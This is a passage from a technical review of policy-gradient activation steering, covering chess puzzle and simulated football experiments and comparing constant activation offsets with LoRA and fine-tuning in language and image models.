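| Last four | 0.354 | 0.725 | 1.546 | 0.632 |
| Last two | 0.194 | 0.300 | 1.133 | 0.626 |
| Last block | 0.152 | 0.104 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
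| Policy head | 0.093 | −0.082 | −1.477 | 0.640 |

Steering the first block alone gives the highest isolated gain and about 95% of the best composed gain, with only 64 numbers per motif. Steering late blocks gives much smaller gains. Adding the three vectors together in the policy head makes the solutions less likely than in the unsteered network.

A likely reason is that the solution is a different move in every puzzle, while an offset close to the output shifts the logits in nearly the same way in every position. Such an offset can favour a type of move, such as long diagonal moves, but the solution rarely differs from its alternatives in that way.

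Results from the other methods support this explanation. A weight change can have different effects in different positions even in a late layer, and fine-tuning does lose less there. When limited to the last block, fine-tuning has a composed gain of 0.400, compared with 0.340 for LoRA, 0.200 for ReFT and 0.104 for PGS. In the policy head, fine-tuning and LoRA still reach about 0.2, while ReFT is close to zero.

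The negative result in the policy head may come from too large a step rather than from a conflict between the motifs. The logit advantage, which is the gain plus the KL, is 0.093 + 0.1 = 0.19 for one vector and −0.082 + 0.640 = 0.56 for three, so the advantages add up almost fully. The KL grows faster than the advantage and outweighs it. Under the quadratic approximation, reducing the summed offset to about 44% of its strength would change the gain from −0.08 to about +0.12.

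### One layer or several

A further experiment added each motif's vector at a single block and compared three placements. The first put all three vectors at the block with the strongest gradient. The second gave each motif a different block, chosen to maximise the combined length of the gradients. The third used the same three blocks as the second but rotated the motifs among them.

| Placement | Isolated gain | Composed gain | Minimum retention | Composed KL |
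|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same block | 0.416 ± 0.007 | 0.764 ± 0.015 | 1.526 ± 0.027 | 0.716 ± 0.009 |
| Different blocks, chosen by gradient | 0.356 ± 0.012 | 0.754 ± 0.022 | 1.600 ± 0.032 | 0.644 ± 0.021 |
| Different blocks, rotated | 0.388 ± 0.009 | 0.774 ± 0.020 | 1.472 ± 0.025 | 0.615 ± 0.025 |

The shared block gives the strongest isolated vectors, but spreading the vectors out achieves a similar composed gain with less KL. The composed gains are within about one standard deviation of each other, so the differences in KL and isolated gain are more informative. The gradient-based choice has the highest retention partly because its isolated gains, the denominator of retention, are the lowest. Rotating the motifs improves both isolated and composed gains, so gradient length is a poor guide to placement.

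*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites earlier findings that, in language models, adding several vectors at one layer can be destructive and that separate layers work better. In chess, however, the shared block did almost as well as the others, as expected if the vectors mostly push in the same useful direction.

Poupart and colleagues also tried a spatial version of PGS, which stores a separate number for every channel and square. It needs 73,728 numbers instead of the channel version's 1,152, but its isolated gain is only 0.208 and its composed gain 0.443. Tactics can occur anywhere on the board, and forty puzzles provide little information about any one square. The channel version combines evidence from the whole board, much as a convolutional layer does. The spatial vectors have a composed KL of only 0.440, which implies an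 overlap of about 0.23 and is consistent with noisier estimates.

### Objectives that conflict

All three chess objectives reward finding a strong move, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a conflict between them. An operator's preferences will often be less compatible. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined a vector that changes a language model's output language with one that shortens its answers. They tested the combination in four models, applying each vector at its own best layer. On average, it did worse than asking for both properties in the prompt, and results varied considerably between languages. The researchers attribute this variation to a partial overlap between the two vectors in later layers.

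Overlap was therefore associated with opposite results in the two studies, although Kang and colleagues measured ordinary angles rather than overlap under the Fisher matrix. The effect of overlap depends on whether the shared part of two vectors helps both objectives. Forcing the vectors to be perpendicular can reduce interference, but *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) points out that this requires knowing all the behaviours in advance and recomputing every vector when a new one is added. Making the chess vectors perpendicular would also remove any useful direction they share.

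Lichess's "quiet move" puzzle label could help to identify that direction. A quiet move gives no check, captures nothing and creates no immediate threat to capture. The fork vector should make the solutions to these puzzles less likely if it mainly favours forcing moves, and more likely if it favours strong moves in general.

Preferences about style would be a harder test. One vector could favor exchanging pieces and another could favor keeping the queens on the board, goals that agree in some positions and conflict in others. If the vectors largely cancelled, the composed KL would fall below the sum of the separate budgets and both gains would shrink. If both gains survived, the layers after the offsets would be expressing each preference where it applies. That would be much stronger evidence for independent controls than results from three tactics that share the same goal.

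## Simulated matches: football teams

Each chess puzzle tested one decision with a known answer. In a football match, ten players on a team each make thousands of decisions, and a reward can depend on several of them. Poupart and colleagues used simulated matches to test PGS under these conditions. In their main comparison, a PGS vector increased one team's completed passes about fivefold. But when they tried other teams and objectives, the target behaviour increased in fewer than half of cases.

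### The teams and objectives

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simulator, a three-dimensional football game with standard rules and eleven players a side. A full match lasts 3,000 steps, at ten steps per second. At each step, a player picks one of 19 actions, such as running in one of eight directions, shooting, or making a short, long or high pass. The simulator includes randomness, so the same shot can have different outcomes.

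Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained and released teams for this simulator in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*. The ten outfield players on a team share one network, and each player feeds it their own observation. Adding an offset to that network therefore steers all ten players.

Poupart and colleagues froze four of these teams: group_pressure, offensive_passer, defensive_passer and flank_pass. Group_pressure learned from defensive rewards to press its opponents, and offensive_passer learned to pass by playing against group_pressure. Defensive_passer learned to exploit a stronger team's weaknesses. Steered variants of such teams could give other teams more varied opponents to train against.

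The three objectives were completed passes, possession regains and shot attempts, and the reward counted the chosen event. Most tests used full matches between a team and a copy of itself, with random seeds not used in fitting. The KL budget was about 0.1 per decision.

### More passing by group_pressure

The main comparison steered group_pressure, which rarely passes, towards completed passes. The table gives means and standard deviations over five matches.

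| Method | Passes attempted | Passes completed | Goal difference | Action KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.8 ± 7.7 | 6.0 ± 4.6 | 0.2 ± 0.4 | |
| Random vector | 17.8 ± 11.5 | 5.6 ± 6.6 | −0.2 ± 0.8 | 0.11 |
| ReFT | 26.0 ± 13.1 | 16.0 ± 13.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | 56.4 ± 23.8 | 32.0 ± 17.7 | −0.4 ± 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.0 ± 11.9 | 4.8 ± 6.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.10 |
| PGS | 64.0 ± 31.0 | 29.8 ± 16.0 | −0.4 ± 1.1 | 0.12 |

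PGS and LoRA increased completed passes by similar amounts, while the random vector and fine-tuning did not increase them. With PGS, the team attempted more passes but still completed 47% of them, the same rate as before steering. With LoRA, it completed 57%.

The standard deviations describe how much individual matches vary. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) explains that uncertainty about the mean is measured by the standard error, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. For five matches, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √5, or 2.0 passes for the unsteered team and 7.2 for PGS. If the matches are independent and the counts roughly normal, a 95% interval for the PGS gain of 23.8 passes runs from about 4 to 43. The increase is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Five matches are too few to distinguish PGS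 from LoRA or even from ReFT.

These intervals are rough because pass counts are unlikely to be normally distributed. A count cannot be negative, and with the random vector the standard deviation exceeds the mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) nevertheless recommends reporting intervals, because conclusions from averages over a few runs can differ substantially from those of a fuller analysis.

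The football spreads also cover less than those in the earlier experiments. In the gridworld and chess, Poupart and colleagues fitted each vector five times with different seeds. In football, the spread is over test matches, so it doesn't show how much the result would change if the vector were fitted on different matches.

Because goal differences are whole numbers, the means and standard deviations determine the results of the five matches in each condition. The unsteered team won one match by a goal and drew four. With PGS, it won one, drew two and lost two. With LoRA, it drew three and lost two. Five matches per condition are too few to show whether more passing harms the team. With this much variation, detecting a change of half a goal per match with 80% probability would take about 50 matches per condition. Song and colleagues estimate that a match takes about a minute to simulate,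 so this would require about 50 minutes of simulation per condition.

### Equal KL with unequal effects

All five interventions had an action KL between 0.10 and 0.12, but the team completed from 4.8 to 32.0 passes depending on the intervention. Most of the change in action probabilities can occur in decisions unrelated to passing.

By a rough calculation, the extra passing requires less than a hundredth of the measured KL of 0.12. The unsteered group_pressure team has the ball 34% of the time, and only one of its ten outfield players can hold it at once, so about 3% of the outfield players' decisions, or roughly 1,000 per match, come from a player who can pass. The unsteered team attempts a pass in about 1.3% of those decisions, and the PGS team does so in about 6.3%, if possession stays the same. A uniform shift of this size has a KL of 0.03 at those decisions, or about 0.001 averaged over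 all ten players' decisions.

The rest of the KL must come from changes in other choices, such as where players run, or from passing changes that were larger than necessary. A random vector can use the whole budget on other choices without affecting passing. A match also leaves plenty of room for side effects, because KL adds up over about 30,000 player decisions.

The failure of fine-tuning is more surprising, since it matched or beat PGS in most of the gridworld and chess tests. It may have failed because rewards in football give a noisier gradient and full fine-tuning spreads this noise over many more weights than LoRA or PGS does, but the comparison doesn't test this.

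### Transfer to other opponents

Poupart and colleagues tested whether a passing vector works only against the opponent in the matches used to fit it. They fitted three more vectors for group_pressure, each from its matches against one of the other teams, and tested each vector against all four teams. Every vector raised the mean number of completed passes against every opponent.

For example, when group_pressure played against offensive_passer, the vector fitted on matches against flank_pass gave 40.0 ± 14.4 completed passes. The vector fitted on matches against defensive_passer gave 29.8 ± 14.8, and the one fitted on matches against offensive_passer itself gave 28.2 ± 12.9. Fitting against the test opponent therefore gave no visible advantage. Poupart and colleagues report that the best vector consistently came from the matches with more passing.

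They also fitted a vector for goals from group_pressure's matches against defensive_passer. Against that opponent, the mean goal difference improved from −1.0 ± 1.2 to 0.2 ± 0.8. In self-play, it fell from 0.2 ± 0.4 to −0.4 ± 0.5. The vector could be exploiting weaknesses specific to defensive_passer, but neither change is clearly larger than the variation between matches.

### Other teams and other objectives

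The broadest test steered all four teams. For each objective, Poupart and colleagues fitted one vector from each team's own matches and another from the matches of the specialist, the team strongest at the target behaviour without steering.

| Objective | Team | No steering | Vector from own matches | Vector from specialist's matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed passes | defensive_passer | 116.0 ± 28.0 | 133.6 ± 70.3 | |
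| | flank_pass | 70.2 ± 14.8 | 28.2 ± 14.3 | 53.0 ± 16.3 |
| | group_pressure | 6.0 ± 4.6 | 12.0 ± 10.0 | 7.8 ± 5.3 |
| | offensive_passer | 49.2 ± 21.5 | 64.4 ± 24.3 | 49.0 ± 15.8 |
| Possession regains | defensive_passer | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 25.6 ± 5.1 | 26.6 ± 1.1 |
| | flank_pass | 35.6 ± 4.0 | 35.0 ± 8.6 | 31.6 ± 3.7 |
| | group_pressure | 91.6 ± 13.2 | 86.2 ± 8.7 | |
| | offensive_passer | 40.8 ± 4.4 | 42.6 ± 7.7 | 43.2 ± 6.2 |
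| Shot attempts | defensive_passer | 7.2 ± 4.7 | 5.6 ± 4.3 | 13.8 ± 6.0 |
| | flank_pass | 9.4 ± 7.2 | 13.4 ± 14.2 | 8.8 ± 7.3 |
| | group_pressure | 10.6 ± 8.6 | 9.4 ± 14.6 | 8.2 ± 5.8 |
| | offensive_passer | 23.6 ± 12.0 | 15.2 ± 7.3 | |

The target behaviour rose in 5 of 12 cases with vectors from the team's own matches and in 4 of 9 with vectors from the specialist's matches. The total, 9 of 21, is slightly lower than expected by chance if steering had no effect.

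Only one of the 21 changes clearly exceeds the variation between matches, and it is in the wrong direction. Steering flank_pass towards completed passes reduced them from 70.2 to 28.2, with a 95% interval for the change of about −63 to −21. Offensive_passer's shots also fell, from 23.6 to 15.2, but that drop could be due to chance. Even group_pressure's passing result shrank, from 29.8 completed passes in the main comparison to 12.0 here.

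The drop in flank_pass's passing may reflect a problem that Song and colleagues found in training, where rewarding passes led to more of them, but most were unnecessary and easily lost the ball. Flank_pass already passes often, so extra attempts from poor positions could end possessions that would otherwise have included several completed passes. Counting its attempts and turnovers would test this explanation. Alternatively, the fitted direction may have been mostly noise, scaled up to the full KL budget.

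Possession regains changed little, with the largest relative change being an 11% fall for flank_pass. Winning the ball back usually depends on several players' positions, and one constant offset may be a poor way to coordinate them.

A study of drones found a similar difference between individual and team objectives. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) steered eight simulated quadrotors that shared a frozen navigation policy. A fixed activation offset slightly improved how well each drone followed a target speed. When the goal was to keep a square formation, the same kind of offset increased the error from 0.280 to 0.466 and reduced the share of collision-free flights from 99.5% to 22.3%.

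Das and colleagues then trained a small network to choose a new offset at every step. This reduced the formation error to 0.096, but only 76.4% of flights avoided collisions. When the network could also rescale features of the activation, the error was 0.086 and 98.5% of flights avoided collisions. Their fixed offset came from a learned feature rather than a policy gradient, so the comparison is between forms of intervention and doesn't cover how PGS chooses its direction.

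### Discounting and the noise from teammates

The discount factor γ strongly affected the passing results. Poupart and colleagues fitted vectors from one match using seven values of γ. Without steering, the team completed 7.4 ± 7.4 passes. The last column of the table below comes from a simple noise model.

| γ | Completed passes | Passer's credit relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 ± 9.0 | 0% |
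| 0.25 | 29.8 ± 15.4 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 18.2 ± 11.7 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 19.6 ± 11.5 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 8.4 ± 7.4 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 9.0 ± 8.3 | 4% |
| 1 | 7.2 ± 3.8 | 0.8% |

In the model, the reward arrives one step after the kick, so the passer's decision has a weight of γ. But the same reward also gives credit to all ten players' decisions at every earlier step, with a weight of γᵏ for decisions k steps before the reward. If the score gradients are equally long and point in unrelated directions, these other contributions add up to noise with a length of about √(10/(1 − γ²)). With γ = 0, the passer gets no credit. With γ = 1, the reward for a pass halfway through the match gives equal credit to 15,000 decisions, only one of which was the pass.

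The model explains why both extremes fail, but it also predicts a good result at γ = 0.9, which the experiment did not find. The spreads are too large to identify the best value. The values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 all did better than the other four, which is stronger evidence than the peak at 0.25.

High discount factors have another source of noise. If a team completes six evenly spaced passes and γ = 1, a decision at the start of the match has a return of 6, one at half-time has 3, and one at the end has 0. After subtracting the mean of 3, PGS reinforces whatever the players did in the first half and discourages whatever they did in the second. This noise averages out over many matches, but the discount test used only one match.

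In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021), Kuba, Wen and colleagues analysed how teammates add noise to a player's gradient. A player cannot tell whether a better outcome came from their own action or a teammate's. They prove a bound on the extra variance that grows linearly with the number of players when every player's gradient uses the value of the whole team's actions. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) reduces this noise by removing teammate-related terms that contribute nothing to the gradient on average, but PGS has no such correction.

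A low discount factor ignores real long-term effects, but this can be worthwhile when data are scarce. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) found that lower discount factors gave better value estimates in small grids when few trajectories were available. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that intermediate values worked best, and that the best value rose with the amount of data. The best γ for PGS might therefore also rise with the number of matches used for fitting.

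Song and colleagues got the most stable results when they trained their teams with γ = 1. This doesn't contradict the PGS results, because Song and colleagues replace raw returns with errors in a learned prediction of the team's future reward. Their settings also reduce the weight of later errors by 5% per step, so an error 14 steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. They also trained on far more matches.

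### Baselines, fitting data and separate vectors

Poupart and colleagues varied other parts of the fitting procedure and again measured completed passes. The low unsteered counts suggest that all these tests used group_pressure.

| What varied | Setting | Completed passes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No steering | 1.8 ± 3.5 |
| | No baseline | 15.2 ± 14.2 |
| | Mean over the trajectory | 25.6 ± 16.2 |
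| | Mean for each player role | 25.6 ± 18.7 |
| | Mean for each role, pooled over batches | 27.8 ± 20.0 |
| | Prediction from the observation | 18.2 ± 18.9 |
| Fitting data | No steering | 5.2 ± 4.3 |
| | Half a match | 16.0 ± 9.3 |
| | One match | 14.6 ± 9.1 |
| | Three matches | 32.6 ± 24.5 |
| | Five matches | 28.4 ± 22.2 |
| Number of vectors | No steering | 2.2 ± 3.0 |
| | One shared vector | 17.2 ± 12.8 |
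| | One per role | 26.0 ± 10.9 |
| | One per player | 14.8 ± 7.4 |
| Importance ratio | No steering | 9.0 ± 4.9 |
| | Without the ratio | 37.2 ± 13.2 |
| | With the ratio | 48.2 ± 16.9 |

The unsteered pass count ranges from 1.8 to 9.0 across tests, so results are comparable only within a test. Every steered mean is higher than the unsteered mean from the same test, which supports the finding that PGS can make this team pass more. But the differences between settings are mostly too small to rank them.

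Subtracting the mean for each role did no better here than subtracting the mean over the trajectory, although there is a good reason to consider roles. In flank_pass, the network's predictions of future reward rise from the centre backs to the forwards, so without a role baseline, a forward's ordinary decision can look better than a defender's good one.

A separate vector for each role gave a higher mean than one shared vector, but a separate vector for each player did not. More vectors allow more specialised changes, but each one is trained on fewer decisions. With only five test matches, chance could explain either difference.

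In the importance-ratio test, group_pressure learned from defensive_passer's decisions in matches between the two teams. Passing increased greatly with or without the ratio, and the difference between the two versions was within the noise. group_pressure completed 48.2 passes in this test, but only 7.8 with a vector from defensive_passer's matches in the test across all four teams. Variation between test matches is unlikely to explain a gap that large. One difference is that the fitting data for the importance-ratio test came from matches against group_pressure, so they may have included more of the situations that a pressing opponent creates.

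## Training studies: how much a constant offset can carry

PGS may have failed in the football tests because a constant offset is too simple to produce the wanted behaviour, or because a good offset exists but PGS didn't find it. Several studies of language and image models help to separate these explanations. They trained constant offsets over many updates, with the model's own weights frozen, and compared the results with models tuned by ordinary reinforcement learning. Some trained the offsets directly on a reward. Others trained them to copy a tuned model, which tests whether a suitable offset exists but not whether training on a reward would find it.

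### Offsets trained on a reward

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* trained one vector for every layer of four language models. Each model wrote many solutions to each mathematics problem, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if it contained the correct answer in a box and 0 otherwise. The policy gradient used each solution's reward minus the mean reward for that problem. The paper also trained LoRA adapters and all the weights in the same way.

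The table gives the percentage of correct answers when training and test problems came from the same dataset. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Dataset | Model | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
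| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors achieved between 80% and 116% of the gain from training all weights. In the one case where they beat full training, LoRA did better still, so full training probably had poor settings there, as the researchers tried only a narrow range. LoRA also beat the vectors in six of the eight rows, which suggests that a correction that varies from token to token often helps.

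Some of these gains may have little to do with mathematics. A model that gets 0.6% on grade-school problems is probably failing to box its answers, and a constant offset is well suited to teaching a fixed format. The Llama Instruct model is a better test because it already solved 66% of GSM8K problems. The vectors matched full training on that model.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* reports a similar experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which turns random noise into an image over 40 steps. The vectors differed between layers, between early and late steps, and between text and image tokens, but were the same for every prompt. One reward measured whether the image contained the requested words, and another, PickScore, predicted which images people prefer. Vectors trained from zero reached 104.6% of the standard LoRA-tuned model's gain on the text reward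 and 103.6% on PickScore, with about 289,000 parameters instead of 18.8 million. When 25 raters compared images from the two models, they preferred the steered model's about half the time.

### Offsets copied from a tuned model

The image researchers also studied eight public image and video models that others had tuned with reinforcement learning. For each, they fitted vectors to make the frozen original's output match the tuned model's at each step, without using the reward. The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the reward gain in the six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in the two video models. The vectors also reproduced side effects of the tuning. For a single prompt, one tuned model's images were 52% as diverse as the original's, and so were the steered model's.

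A simpler way to build the vectors is to average the difference between the tuned and original activations, much as CAA averages over examples. In the image models, this recovered between 12% and 79% of the gain, with 21.5% for text rendering. In that task, the part of the fitted vector perpendicular to the average difference kept 96% of the fitted vector's gain. The average change in activations was therefore a poor guide to the change that improved the output, which supports the main argument for PGS over CAA.

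One offset can help a model write different words for different prompts because its effect depends on attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. If an image token gives 30% of its attention to the text, it receives roughly 30% of a constant shift in what the text tokens pass on. The shift can also change how much attention the text gets. Both effects vary with the prompt. When the researchers gave image tokens the unsteered text signals instead, only 20.5% of the text-rendering gain and 10.5% of the PickScore gain remained.

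Some changes to a model are harder to copy with a vector. Vectors fitted to random weight changes of roughly comparable effect removed 33% to 44% of the mismatch in outputs, while those fitted to changes from reinforcement learning removed 69% to 87%. When supervised training had taught a model to draw an unfamiliar person, vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain, less than a LoRA of the same size. A constant offset seems to work best when training only increases the use of an ability the model already has.

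In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) tuned language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on rewards that a program can check, such as correct answers in mathematics and science, passing tests for code, and satisfying constraints in instruction following. They then added one vector at each of layers 5 to 20 of each original model and trained these vectors to imitate its tuned version. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the vectors contained 40,960 numbers in total, about one for every 100,000 weights. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from tuning.

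This worked when the teacher was a tuned version of the same model. The vectors did much worse with teachers that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and some runs collapsed. When the teacher's text was close to what the student would write, full training, LoRA and vectors performed about equally well. As the difference grew, full training did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the need for corrections that vary with the context, which a constant offset cannot provide.

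They also found that only 1% to 2% of a successful vector's squared length lay in the 10% of directions along which activations vary most, compared with 10% for a random vector. Vectors restricted to the most variable 30% of directions barely improved accuracy. A method such as COAST, which selects directions partly by how much activations vary along them, could therefore miss useful ones.

### Why late layers work less well

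PGS offsets near the output gave small gains in chess, and language models show the same pattern even after extensive training. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained one layer's vector at a time, again on correct mathematical answers. The table gives mean scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Trained | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
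| Nothing | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the first layer | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| Vector at the best layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

These scores come from sampling each token from the model's probabilities. Always choosing the most likely token raises the untrained Qwen model's score to 24.8 and the untrained Llama model's to 21.5. For Llama, this increase is two thirds of the gain from full training, so much of the gain from training here may come from choosing tokens less randomly.

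The vector at Qwen's last layer mostly changes how the answer begins, making "To" much more likely as the first word. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama the word was "Step", and adding it also helped.

An offset at the second-to-last layer passes through one more layer, which has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. Sinii and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the feed-forward part and from the offset's direct effect on the output. When they added the offset after the attention part, Qwen kept over half of its gain and Llama about 70%. Offsets trained for that point did about as well as those added before attention. The feed-forward part is nonlinear, so the offset's effect varied between tokens. In Qwen, for example, it replaced "solution" with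 "calculations" in one place and started a new line or a code comment in another.

Cai and colleagues also found that fixed vectors did badly near the output, while LoRA and full training of the same layers did not. The gradients there were about as large as at early layers, so a weak training signal was not the cause. They then let the strength vary by replacing the fixed vector v with g(h)·v, where g(h) is a number the model computes from the current activation h. This improved results at all four late layers they tested, but a version with a constant g and the same number of parameters did not.

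At late layers the learned g was usually close to 0 or 1, so it acted as a switch. The vectors at these layers also aligned with words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". A constant vector promotes these words everywhere, although they help at some points in an argument and interrupt it at others.

### When a constant correction is exact

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which a constant correction is optimal. The correction, δ, adds a fixed number to each token's logit at every step. An offset at the last hidden layer has nearly the same form, apart from a final normalisation in language models.

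They consider a policy that maximises the expected reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the original model. A larger τ makes deviations more costly. (This KL averages over the new policy's outputs, whereas action KL averages over the original policy's.) After the text o, the ideal policy adds log Z(o, y) to the logit of each token y, where

Z(o, y) = E[ e^(r/τ) ]

Here r is the final reward, and the average runs over the ways in which the original model might continue after y. A constant δ gives the ideal policy if

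log Z(o, y) = δ(y) + c(o)

for every text o that the model can reach. The term c(o) can be anything, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. The correction to one token relative to another must therefore be the same in every context.

Suppose the model makes a single choice between tokens A and B, with τ = 1. Then log Z is just the reward.

| Case | Rewards for A and B in context 1 | Rewards for A and B in context 2 | Ideal change in A's logit relative to B's |
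|---|---|---|---|
| Condition holds | 1 and 0 | 3 and 2 | +1 in both contexts |
| Condition fails | 1 and 0 | 2 and 3 | +1 in context 1, −1 in context 2 |

When the condition holds, adding 1 to A's logit is ideal in both contexts, even if the original probabilities differ. If the model chose A 50% of the time in context 1 and 10% in context 2, this raises the probabilities to 73% and 23%. When the condition fails, no constant is ideal for both contexts. If the contexts are equally common and both choices start at 50%, the best constant is zero, so steering has no effect.

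An offset at an earlier layer can avoid this limit, which is a likely reason early and middle layers do better. Otherwise the correction itself has to depend on the input, for example through a gate or an offset optimised for each prompt.

Cohen and colleagues also cover cases where the condition holds only approximately. For rewards between 0 and R and texts of T tokens, they prove that

gain ≥ (V/R) · (1 − e^(−R/τ)) − R · ε · √(T/8)

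where V is the average variance of the reward for a given prompt under the original model. In this formula ε is not a KL budget but the largest distance between the ideal correction and the constant one, after allowing for c(o). Take a model that solves each problem half the time, so that V = 0.25 for a reward of 0 or 1. With τ = 1 and 800 tokens, the guaranteed gain is 0.158 − 10ε, which is positive only if ε is below about 0.016. That is very strict for a correction with one entry per token in the vocabulary. A constant can still help when the guarantee fails, but the formula shows why long answers are harder to cover.

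### Different vectors with similar effects

Cai and colleagues tested whether only one direction works, in which case PGS would have to estimate it accurately. They trained eight sets of vectors in turn, making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones at its layer, and then used each set alone. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 67.5% of science questions correctly with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. Accuracy generally fell less from set to set in larger models.

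Sinii and colleagues got a less favourable result. They trained three mutually perpendicular vectors at layer 14 and another three at layer 15, and accuracy fell with each one. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Cai and colleagues steered sixteen layers at once, so a new set of vectors could spread its effect differently across layers, while Sinii and colleagues steered only one layer. Cai and colleagues also used a teacher that gave feedback on every token, while Sinii and colleagues had one reward per answer.

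In the image study, two vectors fitted for text rendering from different starting points achieved nearly the same gain, although their cosine similarity was only 0.33. A PGS vector could therefore be useful even if it pointed in a quite different direction from a fully trained one, so the reliable way to compare them is by their effects on behaviour.

Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models. Vectors from the base Qwen2.5-1.5B raised the Instruct version's mean score from 13.4 to 23.2, almost as high as the 23.8 it reached with its own vectors. Other transfers helped much less. Vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the mathematics version only 5% of the gain it got from its own vectors.

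At least part of the vectors' effect also depends on the prompt format they were trained with. When the base Llama model and the Instruct model used the same prompt template, the base model's vectors gave the Instruct model 74% of the gain it got from its own. When the Instruct model used a different template, the base model's vectors did not help, and its score went from 11.8 to 11.7.

### Using outcome gradients to choose components

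Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling LLM Reasoning through Integrated Policy Gradient*, compute nearly the same gradients as PGS but use them differently. Their method, IPG, weights the score gradient at each token by how much better the outcome was than expected. It does this at several points as the activation grows from a reference value, such as zero, to its actual value. For a reference of zero, the importance of component i of the activation is

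Σ h_i · (average over the path of advantage · ∂log π(a|o)/∂h_i)

with the sum running over tokens. The advantage is the return minus its expected value. Following the path gives a fuller estimate of a component's contribution than a single gradient, which only measures the effect of a small change.

Li and colleagues average these scores over a small set of problems and select the highest-scoring components. While the model runs, they multiply these components by a factor γ to strengthen them (γ > 1) or weaken them (γ < 1). The change is proportional to each component's current value, so it varies with the input, unlike a PGS offset.

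In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, strengthening the selected components raised GSM8K accuracy from 82.4% to 84.6%, compared with 82.9% for random components. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 33.3%, compared with 26.8% for random components. Weakening the selected components lowered GSM8K accuracy to 10.7%, while weakening random ones lowered it only to 79.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, strengthening the selected components raised GSM8K accuracy from 85.9% to 86.8%, and weakening them lowered it to 50.4%.

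The large drops show that outcome gradients can identify components the model depends on. They are weaker evidence that the same gradients can improve the model, because damaging an important component is much easier than improving it.

### Many updates or one gradient

These results support PGS's use of a constant offset more than its way of calculating that offset. Both studies that trained language-model vectors on rewards started the vectors at zero and subtracted the mean reward for each problem. Their first gradient was therefore a PGS vector, apart from its length and any rescaling by the optimiser. PGS stops at that gradient, while both studies continued training with new samples from the steered model after every update.

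The training studies used far more data than Poupart and colleagues, who fitted each chess vector to 40 puzzles. Sinii and colleagues used 2,048 new answers for each update in their single-layer experiments. The image researchers used 576 images per update for 1,500 updates on text rendering, or 864,000 images in total. Poupart and colleagues also tried repeated PGS updates in the gridworld, without any benefit, but those updates reused one batch from the unsteered policy.

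New samples matter most when success is rare. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.63% of GSM8K problems. If all problems were equally hard, a batch with one answer to each of 40 problems would contain no correct answer 78% of the time. Every reward would then be zero, and so would the PGS vector. Even with the 64 answers per problem used in training, two thirds of problems would contribute nothing to the first update. Once a few correct answers have moved the vector in a useful direction, later batches contain more correct answers and therefore more information.

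The language-model vectors could also grow to any length, so their gains don't show how much a KL budget of 0.1 would allow.

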